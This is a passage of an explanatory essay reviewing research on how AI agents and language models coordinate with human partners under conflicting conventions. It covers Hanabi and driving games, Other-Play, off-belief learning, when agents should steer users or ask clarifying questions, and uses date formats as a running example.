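| Best response to an imitation of people | 19.4 (20) | 11.9 (12) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 (16) | 11.6 (6) |
| Self-play | 10.2 (14) | 6.3 (0) |
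| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.9 (0) | 14.6 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1, not told | 5.4 (0) | 14.4 (18) |
| The stand-ins with each other | 22.8 (23) | 20.9 (21) |

Fictitious Co-Play did much worse here than in Overcooked, even with 144 training partners. Hints can mean so many things that independent training runs probably never arrive at the meanings this community uses. Off-Belief Learning, which did best in the two-player game, is designed to learn a policy that uses no conventions and relies only on what the task itself makes clear.

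Recordings of the community's own games helped a great deal when there were enough of them. The best response in the table was trained on the 1,858 two-player games that entrants may use. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained the same method on their full collection of over 100,000 games, it scored 22.6, almost as high as the stand-ins scored with each other. Few groups of users could supply that many examples.

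A written description of the conventions was a poor substitute. It nearly doubled the two-player score of DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, but the model still scored 0 in at least half its games. In three-player games the description made almost no difference. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games, and it is now an old model.

### Who goes first

Some newer language models have faced a simpler problem, in which a pedestrian and a car approach a crossing and one has to go first. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a game. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by changing speed. The first across gains 50, and in a collision the car loses 100 and the pedestrian 150. The pair do well if either player lets the other go first.

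Yang and colleagues recorded 3,456 rounds between 96 people and compared the good rounds with the bad ones. In good rounds, the outcome was clear early, and one player claimed priority while the other gave way. The player who was closer or faster usually went first. When the players started equal, the car, which had less to lose, went first more often. Like Oberlin's telephone callers, the players used something they could both see to decide who did what.

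Yang and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models were too slow to play live, so each took over from a recorded player for two seconds at a time while the other player's recorded movements continued. With only a description of the game, three of the models ran a higher risk of collision than people did but got across first no more often. GPT-5.4-Mini was safer than people but too hesitant. Yang and colleagues then added to the prompt the three principles they had found in good rounds. With these principles, the same three models ran a lower risk of collision than people and got across first about as often.

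For a live test, Yang and colleagues trained small, fast networks to copy DeepSeek's choices, and 24 new people played 72 rounds each. Pairs scored nearly four times as much with the three principles as with the plain description, and 43% more than the pairs of people in the earlier experiment. But the principles improved by only 12% on a prompt that simply gave priority to avoiding collisions, so much of the gain required no knowledge of how people decide who goes first.

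When the agents played each other, networks that only imitated the recorded players did worse than the network that had learned the principles. Imitating only the best rounds was worse than imitating all of them, because the training data then had no examples of people recovering from a bad start. Fictitious Co-Play's weaker training partners helped for a similar reason.

### Making a new convention in conversation

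Assistants mostly communicate with people in words, and they often start without a shared convention. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested whether GPT-5 could create one with a partner. They used abstract figures much like those in Hawkins and colleagues' experiment, where people's descriptions got shorter as they settled on names.

Each pair saw the same ten figures. One player described a figure, the other tried to pick it out, and both then saw the result. They swapped roles every round and played 50 rounds, five for each figure. The researchers kept data from 109 people, some paired with each other and some with GPT-5. Nobody was told whether their partner was a person or GPT-5. GPT-5 also played with copies of itself. The table shows how the pairs changed from the first ten rounds to the last ten.

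| Pair | Correct choices | Words per description |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 at the end |

The copies of GPT-5 began about as badly as the mixed pairs, so they didn't start with a shared set of names. They developed one within a few rounds and repeated the names almost word for word, hardly shortening them, whereas people soon agreed on a few words.

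People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. Analogies such as "the ice skater" made up 68% of the descriptions in human pairs and 5% in pairs of GPT-5 copies. GPT-5 usually listed shapes and their positions, sometimes adding an analogy. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a name that GPT-5 did not adopt. GPT-5 was more likely to reuse the words of its last description if its partner had understood it, but only when that partner was a copy of itself.

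In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether these differences in style explained the failure. They told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They then compared 39 mixed pairs that used this "humanlike" prompt, 39 that used the original prompt and 32 human pairs.

The new prompt made GPT-5's style more like that of human pairs. Its descriptions were about as short and had a similar share of analogies, and it reused successful descriptions more than failed ones. About 59% of its partners thought it was human, compared with 12% under the original prompt. Accuracy also improved slightly, but pairs of a human and GPT-5 still made more mistakes than human pairs and reused fewer of each other's words. Copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt were brief, consistent and accurate when paired with each other.

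Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to interpret the figures in similar ways before they can agree on names. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5 interpreted the figures differently from people or failed to learn from their choices. If it interpreted them differently, that problem would matter little for dates, since an assistant can read "25/03" as well as anyone. The researchers used GPT-5 in October 2025 at low reasoning effort, so the result may not hold for later models or for GPT-5 at higher reasoning effort.

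Training may help where prompting did not. Jones and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Vaduguru and others, in which models that handle both images and text formed conventions with human listeners only after being trained to do so. The training rewarded the models for being understood and penalized long messages, the same two considerations that speakers weigh in the model by Hawkins and colleagues. Because the trained model was always the speaker, the study did not test whether it could adopt a name that a person had proposed.

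Models can also fail to coordinate with copies of themselves. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave 32 models mazes to solve, first alone and then with a copy. Each copy saw only part of the maze, and the two had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse together than alone. In one failure, one copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the early messages didn't reveal the mistake. A date such as 03/04 can hide a disagreement in the same way. Stronger models such as o3 often avoided such mistakes by explaining their notation in the first message.

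### Average scores and minority conventions

Most of these tests average an agent's score over its partners, as Stone and colleagues proposed. When users follow conflicting conventions, an agent that fails a whole group can still have the highest average. For example, the agent that always writes the month first averages 0.7, so it would rank above an agent that scored 0.65 with everyone.

In the CoMeDi study, an agent could have failed with five of the 25 participants and still scored almost as high on average as the expert human partner. The other 20 mostly followed the same convention. An agent that scored 4 with each of them and 0 with the remaining five would have averaged 3.2, compared with the expert's 3.25.

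Training an agent to maximize its average score has the same weakness. If only 1% of users put the day first, an agent that always writes the month first averages 0.99 over ten exchanges, and one that learns to copy the user averages 0.999. Training therefore rewards adapting very little, even though adapting raises the score for the 1% from 0 to 0.9.

A group may also be missing from the training population. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup, so partners trained for the highest score make only onion soup. An agent trained with them by Fictitious Co-Play spoils the plan of a person who wants to make tomato soup. This example involves a preference, but an agent would have the same trouble with a convention that none of its training partners used.

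The Hanabi challenge can't reveal such failures, because all its stand-ins learned from players who use the H-Group conventions. An agent could get the highest score in the challenge and still be a poor partner for people who use hints to mean something else. The figure-naming study didn't test conflicting conventions either, because nobody arrived with an established name that conflicted with a partner's.

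Scores for each kind of partner are more informative than an average. In the results Biswas and colleagues report, the second-best agent averaged 57.5%, but it succeeded every time with one partner and never with another. Their own agent's worst result was 60%. But each game involved only one partner, so an agent could follow that partner's convention without making things harder for anyone else.

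## Could one fixed policy serve everyone?

An agent that treats everyone the same way doesn't have to identify each user's convention. In the date example, it could always write the month first, which suits only the 70% of users who follow A. It could use each order half the time. Or it could write the month as a word, as in "4 March", which nobody will misread. This format takes up more room and is harder to paste into a spreadsheet, so suppose it scores 0.95 instead of 1.

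| Fixed policy | A users | B users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's convention (always month first) | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Compromise (each order half the time) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Convention-free form ("4 March") | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A convention-free policy relies only on what the task itself makes clear. Here it gives both the best average and the best result for the worst-off group, but these two aims can conflict. The compromise, for example, raises the B users' score from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.50. If 97% of users put the month first, always doing so would average 0.97 and beat writing in words, but the other 3% would still score 0.

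Words can also beat adaptation when the agent and the user exchange few messages. The agent that opens with the month first and then copies the user averages 1 − 0.3/n over n exchanges, which is below the 0.95 that words score until the sixth exchange. B users alone average 1 − 1/n, so words serve them better until the twentieth.

Every format relies on some convention. "4 March" works only for people who read English, and "2026-03-04" only for people who know that the month comes before the day. A single format therefore works for everyone the agent deals with only if they all already share its convention.

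### Other-Play

Designers won't always know which option is neutral, and Other-Play is a way to train an agent to find it. It comes from Hu and colleagues' paper with the ten levers, where nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random will match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The tenth lever is worth less, but no other lever has the same value, so two strangers who look for a lever they can't confuse with any other will both pull it and score 0.9.

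Self-play settles on one of the nine instead, so Other-Play changes the partner. It looks for:

π* = the policy π that maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries φ

Here π¹ and π² are the parts of the policy that control the first and second player, and a symmetry φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. A policy that always pulls lever 3 is now paired with a copy whose "lever 3" could be any of the nine, so it scores 0.11 on average. No symmetry can swap the 0.9-point lever with another, because it is worth a different number of points, so a policy that always pulls it scores 0.9 every time.

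Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the partner's designer can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes that the options have no labels both sides could recognise, and it does not account for knowledge about what most people do. For dates, Other-Play would treat the two numeric orders as interchangeable and choose words. If words were not an option, it would score 0.5, because it would ignore that 70% of users put the month first.

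In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player during training. Hu and colleagues trained agents with several network designs and paired them up. Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.5 to 15.3 out of 25. When the agents were also trained to predict which of their cards were playable, it raised the score from 17.7 to 22.1. Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. If a game ended in three mistakes, the points scored before then still counted.

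Companies that agreed to use Other-Play would still each write their own code for it. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough* (2026) tested whether that matters by training agents with several versions of the code. Agents from different versions coordinated about as well as agents from separate runs of one version, although the test covered only one game, Yokai.

Other-Play blocks only conventions that treat interchangeable things differently. One of the Hanabi agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Other-Play allows that rule because it stays the same when the colours are shuffled, yet no stranger would guess it. The method can also have several best policies that fail when paired with each other, which *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* shows with a two-stage lever game. Suppose two players happen to pull the same one of two equal levers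 and then play again. They will match again if both repeat their choice or both switch, however the levers are labelled, but not if one repeats and the other switches. The designers therefore also need to agree on a tie-breaking rule.

### Off-belief learning

Another approach is to limit what an agent infers from its partner's actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, give the example of a Hanabi player who is told that a card is green. If the pair have agreed to hint a colour only when the card is playable, the player also learns that the card is playable.

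An off-belief agent chooses its best action on two assumptions. It treats everything its partner has done so far as the work of a fixed policy, π₀, and it expects everyone to follow the policy it is learning, π₁, from now on. The value it gives to a position is:

V(h) = the average of V^π₁(τ) over the possible histories τ, weighted by how likely each would be, given h, if everyone had followed π₀

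Here h is what the player has seen, and τ is a full history of the game, including the hidden cards. At level 1, π₀ acts at random. A hint chosen at random reveals only what it literally states about the hidden cards, so the agent has no basis for a private code.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. They share a score. Alice can switch on a light, which leaves the score unchanged, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which loses 5 points, or end the game, which gains 1. Bob can guess, which gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess, which gains 0.5.

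Self-play agents always use the light. Some learn that "on" means cat and others that it means dog, so when agents from different runs are paired, they score +10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. A level-1 Bob treats the light as random. Guessing would then score 0 on average, so he declines to guess and the pair get 0.5. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the pet and they get 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes it. She does this only because she expects Bob to act sensibly from then on. An agent that expected Bob's next move to be random as well would take the 1 point and stop.

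If Alice follows the majority and a share p of Bobs take "on" to mean cat, she scores 10p − 10(1 − p) on average. This beats the 5 she would get from the barrier option only when p is above 0.75. With the 70% majority from the date example, she would average 4, so she should still choose the barrier option.

Higher levels bring back some conventions in a controlled way. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 player had taken them, a level-3 agent as if a level-2 player had, and so on. A level-2 agent can infer, for instance, that a partner who passed up an apparently good move had a reason. Because every training run starts from the same random player, separate runs mostly arrive at the same inferences. In Hanabi, level 1 scored 20.9 in self-play and cross-play, while level 4 scored 24.1 in self-play and 23.8 in cross-play.

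Doing without conventions therefore lowered the score by about 13% in Hanabi, compared with 10% in the lever game and 50% in the game with the pet. The loss was greater when the partner had its own conventions. With a network that imitated human players, level 1 averaged 13.6 and level 4 averaged 16.8.

### The convention gap

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much Hanabi players learn from hints beyond their literal content. Players build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5, and playing a card that doesn't fit its stack is a mistake. For each play, the researchers calculate the chance of a mistake given only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The convention gap is the average of these chances minus the share of plays that are actually mistakes.

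In one of their examples, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. Given the cards in view, the card could be any of eight remaining copies, and three of them fit (one red 2 and two blue 4s). The predicted chance that playing it fails is therefore 5/8, or 62.5%. If people in such positions failed only 5% of the time, they would probably be learning something more from their partners' choice of hints.

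*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) used this measure to compare people with five levels of off-belief agents. The table combines that paper's gaps with the earlier paper's failure rates, each rounded separately.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
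| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

The gap doesn't measure skill. People have a larger gap than level 5, but human games average 18.52 points and level 5 averages 24.16. People played cards that looked riskier on a literal reading, and they also failed more often than level 5. An agent that plays only cards it is certain about has a gap of zero, whatever its score. A positive gap also doesn't prove that a pair shares a convention, since a partner who prefers to hint playable cards will produce one too.

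The human figure also doesn't describe people in general, because the games came from 155 players on a website whose community publishes and teaches the H-Group conventions. The gap might be much smaller among casual players.

These players' results reflect a move their community teaches called the finesse, in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play another. When someone played a card straight after a colour hint about that card, the gap was about 40 points for both people and level 5. When the colour hint was about a different card, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for level 5, which rarely made such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express this kind of hint, because each level builds on a fixed reading of past actions. If so, an agent would have to learn the finesse from the people who use it.

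People who are used to conventions may also see signals where a partner intends none. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games that 228 people had played with three older agents. One of them, Outer, gave informative hints without considering how the person would interpret them. Another, Full, chose hints to get the person to make a particular move. If the hints are read literally, people took similar risks with both agents, with predicted failure rates of 41% for Outer and 38% for Full. But they actually failed 34% of the time with Outer and 14% with Full.

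The contrast was sharpest for cards that no hint had pointed to. Pairs of people failed on 22% of these plays, compared with the 69% predicted if hints meant only what they literally stated. People playing with the three agents failed on 84%, which was worse than the 72% predicted on the same basis. Misread signals would explain this, though the measure can't establish what the players were thinking. An assistant that writes "4 March" avoids this problem because the date can be read only one way.

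### Do people and models choose the neutral option?

The assistant can choose on its own to write dates in words, but in the lever game the odd lever pays nothing unless both players pull it. Game theorists call the odd lever a focal point, an option that stands out so that each player expects the other to choose it. People don't always use focal points. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) found in several experimental games that players readily coordinated on an option of a different kind from the rest when no option was prominent, but not when some were. If two of the nine equal levers had been painted bright red, players might not have settled on the odd lever, which paid 0.9.

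It is also hard to predict how people will reason about such a choice. They may use team reasoning, asking which rule would serve the pair best if both followed it, or they may guess which option the other person will be drawn to without much thought. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested these explanations in two experiments. One strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported guessing. Other-Play resembles team reasoning, so an agent trained with it may fail with people who are guessing.

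Language models have trouble here too. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had them play the game with the cat and the dog and told them to aim for a high score with independently developed partners. Most pairs of different models scored well below the safe 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that neither meaning of the light was better, but it chose "on" for cat and called that the usual reading. GPT-5.2 described "on" for dog as natural.

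Stronger models were not reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the barrier, GPT-5.2 removed it about 75% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the barrier only about 5% of the time, yet the copies did not agree on what the light meant.

Some models that wrote programs to play the game tried to assign the signals by alphabetical order, so that "cat" went with the first signal, but they differed on whether the first signal was "on" or "off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*). In another game, models could pull a lever that paid slightly more than the others or one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs and Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher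 payment, so the two would never have matched.

Hayler and colleagues gave the agents a short instruction to avoid any signal or division of roles that they could swap for an equivalent one, and the agents then consistently removed the barrier. Developers would have to agree on the instruction, but that is easier than agreeing on every convention. The instruction doesn't help with human partners, who will not have read it.

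### Opening neutrally and then adapting

An agent can stop being neutral after the first exchange. Suppose the assistant writes its first date in words and then copies whichever order the user has used. It scores 0.95 once and 1 from then on, or 0.995 on average over ten exchanges, with both A and B users. The agent that opened with the month first scored only 0.9 with B users. If the user's first date is ambiguous, the assistant can keep writing dates in words until the user writes a clear one.

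With the neutral opening, the user also doesn't need to recognise a focal point, provided the agent can choose a form that works whatever the user expects. But the agent needs a separate way to adapt, such as the inference from a user's own dates described earlier, because off-belief learning can't supply one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture how people adapt to each other and introduce conventions in the middle of a game. A level-1 agent that had seen a partner use colour hints to mean "play this card" twenty times would still treat the next one as random.

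The instruction Hayler and colleagues wrote had a similar side effect. The agents kept taking the safe option in games where a pair could have formed a convention as they played. Hayler and colleagues consider this less bad than relying on a convention the partner doesn't share, which seems right for a single encounter. But with a user who returns every day, the small losses from staying neutral add up.

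### When no neutral form exists

Two drivers approaching each other on a road must each keep to one side, and some people keep left by convention while others keep right. Swapping left and right leaves the problem unchanged, so Other-Play can do no better than choose a side at random, and half the encounters end in a crash. Off-belief learning doesn't help either, because it works by reinterpreting past actions, and Hu and colleagues point out that there are none when both players act once and at the same time. Their method is then no different from self-play.

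In such a case, following the majority's convention gives the best average result of any fixed policy. If 70% of drivers keep right, always keeping right succeeds 70% of the time, while choosing a side at random succeeds only 50% of the time. Neither rate is tolerable on a road, so countries impose one side by law. A robot that meets someone in a corridor can instead stop and let the person pass on either side. Like removing the barrier, this has a drawback but works with everyone.

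Whether a neutral form exists can also depend on who is writing. An assistant can avoid ambiguity in its own messages by spelling out the month in dates, but it can't choose how users write theirs. If a user tells it to pay an invoice on "03/04", it has to pick a reading or ask.

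## When should an agent lead a user to another convention, and when should it ask?

An agent can reach an agreement with a user by asking or by steering. Steering means acting on a convention the user does not yet follow to see whether they will switch to it, and it makes sense only if that convention is better than the user's own.

### When steering pays

Suppose a match on the user's convention is worth 1 per round and a match on another convention is worth 1.5. An agent that follows the user scores T over T rounds. An agent that steers scores nothing in the first round, because the two don't match. The user then switches with probability α, known as the user's adaptability, and the pair score 1.5 in each remaining round. If the user doesn't switch, the agent gives in and they score 1 in each. The average gain from steering is:

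(T − 1)(1.5α + 1 − α) − T = 0.5α(T − 1) − 1

So steering pays if α is above 2/(T − 1).

| Rounds | Steering pays if α is above |
|---|---|
| 3 | never |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.04 |

In three rounds, even a user who is certain to switch only makes up for the point lost in the first.

These thresholds change a lot with different payoffs. If the better convention is worth only 1.1, steering takes more than eleven rounds to become worthwhile, even when the user is certain to switch. If a mismatch scores −2 instead of 0, the threshold for ten rounds rises from 0.22 to 0.67. The user may also lose points by switching from a familiar convention. If that loss is 2 points, the threshold for ten rounds is 0.4.

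The formula also assumes that the agent sees the user's next move before making its own. If both move at once, the agent has to keep using the other convention for a second round to find out whether the user has switched. For a user who decides after the first mismatch whether to switch, the threshold for ten rounds is then about 0.36.

### Estimating a partner's adaptability

The agent doesn't know α when it meets a new user. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) built a robot that estimates α while working. Their bounded-memory adaptation model assumes that a person follows one of several ways of doing the task and remembers only the last k steps. In the model, the person assumes that the robot's way is the one it used most often in those steps. If that way differs from their own, they switch to it with probability α and otherwise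 keep their own.

The robot considers five possible values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and starts by treating them as equally likely. Each time the person refuses to switch, it multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α, the chance of a refusal, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Its average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after one refusal and to 0.17 after two.

In the ten-round example, the agent should therefore try steering once, since its estimate of 0.5 is well above the threshold of 0.22. After a refusal, nine rounds remain and the threshold is 0.25, so a second attempt would just break even. After two refusals, the estimate is far below the threshold of 0.29, and the agent should give in. The robot's own planning looks further ahead, because it also considers what each action would reveal about α.

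A robot with too short a memory can misjudge whether a person is adapting. In a pilot study with 30 people, the robot's model had a memory of one step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot switched to each other's way at the same moment, like the two copiers in the date example. When the person then went back to their original way, the robot mistook this for adapting, because it had just used that way itself. Nikolaidis and his co-authors used a memory of three steps in the main experiment.

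### Carrying a table

In that experiment, a person and a robot carry a table through a door. They can turn it so that the robot faces the door, which gives its sensors a clear view, or faces away. Sixty-nine people took part online by clicking buttons and watching videos of the result. The instructions made the worse option look closer, and the researchers left out anyone who preferred the robot's option from the start.

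Each person worked with one of three robots. One never gave way, and another learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them. The third used the model, so it began with the better option and gave way if the person seemed unlikely to switch. Of the people who worked with the third robot, 57% ended up using the better option, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference. Everyone whose robot never gave way switched, because they couldn't finish otherwise.

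People rated the robot that used the model as more trustworthy than the one that never gave way, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). They weren't significantly more satisfied with it. A fifth of those who worked with the robot that never gave way commented negatively on its behaviour, and some thought its engineers had designed it badly.

Nikolaidis and colleagues expected that people who had seen the robot give in would trust it more and so be more willing to follow it later. To test this, they had 43 people carry the table four times and reset the robot's estimate of α halfway through. Trust rose among those who had refused to switch, but so did their confidence that their own way worked, and only 13% of them switched in the second half.

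A third experiment tested whether people behave the same way in a different task. After carrying the table, 58 people met the robot in a hallway, where each had to choose a side. Of those who had refused to adapt to the robot when carrying the table, 79% refused again in the hallway. Some said they expected the robot to give in because it had done so last time. Those who had adapted split evenly between adapting again and refusing.

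These results suggest that α is not a fixed trait. When an agent gives in, the user learns that holding out works, so steering is less likely to succeed next time. The formula covers only a single attempt, so it leaves out this effect.

### Agents that learn to lead

An agent can also learn to steer without explicitly estimating α. ConventionPlay, the training method of Sriraman and colleagues, uses three levels of agents. Level-0 agents each follow a single convention. Level-1 agents can adapt to several conventions but not all, because each trains with partners that follow a random subset of the conventions. The level-2 agent, which developers would use, trains with both level-0 and level-1 agents.

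Agents trained only with level-0 partners, like most of those tested in Overcooked, learn to follow whatever their partner does, because none of their training partners could have done anything better. Training with level-1 partners changes this, because an agent that tries a valuable convention first will sometimes succeed and can still fall back on the partner's usual one.

Sriraman and colleagues tested ConventionPlay in three simulated tasks: matching a partner's action over twenty rounds, meeting at one of six landmarks, and building an object with a choice of tools. When some conventions were worth more than others, they report that it did 10–50% better than other methods with adaptable partners and 0–5% worse with rigid ones. The loss was larger in one version of the building task, where ConventionPlay scored about 74 out of 100 with rigid partners and the best other method scored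 about 81.

The losses come from probing. When a partner was committed to the least valuable convention, most of the other agents adopted that convention within one to three rounds, while the ConventionPlay agent took three to six. In the building task, the other agents often got stuck when paired with an adaptable partner because each side waited for the other to commit, a problem that an agent willing to lead avoids.

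The method can also give rare conventions more weight. Sriraman and colleagues group the level-0 agents by convention, pick a group at random, and pick a training partner from it. In the matching game, this raised the score by up to 40% when common conventions had dominated the original training. However, the test partners were spread evenly across the conventions, which real users seldom are.

All the partners were simulated and could not lose patience, but a real person may well stop using an assistant after seeing it get their dates wrong three to six times in a row.

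### Showing a convention while helping

Leading a user to another convention does less harm if the first round isn't a complete failure. *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2022) studies a robot arm that people control with a joystick. The robot guesses which object the person wants and then helps to reach it. If a notepad lies beside a marker, pushing the joystick straight towards the notepad doesn't show the robot which one the person wants. An exaggerated push to the far side of the notepad would make it clear, but new users don't know that.

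The robot therefore exaggerates its own movement. At each moment it works out which object the person probably wants and which joystick push would have made that clearest. It moves the arm in that direction, provided this doesn't set the task back by more than a fixed amount. The person gets help with the current object and sees how to ask for it more efficiently next time.

Twenty-seven people used this robot, one that didn't demonstrate anything, or one that came with written instructions. People who used the demonstrating robot followed its convention more often than those who had no guidance. They also did better than those with written instructions in two of the three arrangements of objects. Demonstration again worked better than instructions with a strange convention in which small side-to-side movements meant "open the drawer" and larger ones meant "fetch the soup can".

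Eight of the nine people who used the demonstrating robot learned its convention within one or two tries. The ninth never did, and pushed the joystick the other way to cancel out the robot's guidance. The learning didn't carry over to a new arrangement, where people in all three groups hardly improved. The robot gave no assistance there, so they may have seen no reason to exaggerate.

An assistant can do something similar by writing "4 March (2026-03-04)", which the user can read at once and may later copy. If we subtract 0.05 points for the extra length, steering for ten rounds is worthwhile whenever α is above about 0.01. But a user who loses nothing by keeping their own format has less reason to change it, so α is likely to be lower too.

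### When a question is worth asking

Instead of testing what a user will do, an agent can ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a general rule for when it should. The value of a question q is the average score the agent can expect once it has the answer, minus the score it can expect by acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b is what the agent believes now, b_y is what it would believe after hearing answer y, and V is the average score of the best action given those beliefs. The agent should ask only if this value is greater than the burden of the question on the user.

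In the date example, a truthful answer removes all doubt, so the value of asking equals the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong, which follows from the beliefs worked out earlier.

| Evidence | Best guess is right | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cue for A (month first) | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| Cue for B (day first) | 0.794 | 0.206 |

The assistant has to multiply each value by the harm a mismatch would cause. If a question bothers the user a tenth as much as a wrong date, the assistant should ask when it has no cue or a cue for B, but not when it has a cue for A. If a wrong date is ten times as harmful as in that case, perhaps because it delays a payment, the assistant should ask even after a cue for A.

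This rule gives the highest average score, but it treats the two groups differently. If every user gives a cue and a question is a tenth as bad as a mismatch, the agent asks nine in ten B users and one in ten A users, so B users, the minority, answer most of the questions. The remaining tenth of B users, whose cue pointed to A, are the only users who still get the wrong order.

One answer can also settle many later cases. With no cue, asking about date order is worth 0.3 for a single date and 3 for ten, unless the user's own dates would have revealed the order anyway. But an assistant that can write "4 March" already scores 0.95, so asking can add at most 0.05 to its score per date. Questions are therefore more useful for reading a user's ambiguous dates than for writing dates to them.

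Dong and colleagues had language models apply the rule by estimating the probabilities themselves and simulating the answers a user might give. They tested this on guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, choosing a flight and shopping online. A correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so the same doubt could justify a question in one task and not in the other. In 18 of 20 conditions, the method matched or beat the best alternatives, including agents that asked questions until their confidence passed a threshold tuned for the task. But the researchers set the penalty for asking a question themselves, and a real assistant would have to estimate it for each user.

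### How often models ask

Until recently, language models rarely asked clarifying questions. Models averaged 24.2% for asking them on *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well assistants support their users' control over their own decisions. Twelve of the older models scored under 10%, while the newest at the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit.

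The older models often stayed silent about ambiguity they could recognise. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten of them 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One, for example, was about when a television series started, but didn't specify the United States or Britain. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But when they simply had to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. They asked even less when given background passages. Su and Cardie suggest that training had rewarded answers rather than admissions of doubt.

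*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on longer office tasks, each missing a piece of information. Each model had 100 sessions and could ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh because every task was missing something, though the gap was sometimes harmless.

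A clearer fault was that the models asked too late. GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. To measure the effect of delay, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at fixed points in other tasks. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. In one set of short tasks where the goal was unclear, agents solved 40% of the tasks without the information, 78% if they got it a tenth of the way through, and 50% if they got it 30% of the way through. By 70% of the way through, the information no longer helped. Agents could be told about a missing data source later, up to about halfway through.

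Conflicting conventions can cause the same kind of damage. In an example from the same paper, an agent spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before finding that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Asking at the second step would have prevented the wasted work.

More questions aren't always better, though. According to *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people don't usually ask when someone's wording is ambiguous, and the ambiguity often seems to be a deliberate way to save effort. When they do ask, they often act first and then check that they did the right thing. An assistant could do the same by scheduling a payment and writing, "I've set this for 4 March. Is that what you meant by 03/04?" This suits actions the assistant can undo, and the user only needs to reply if the date is wrong.

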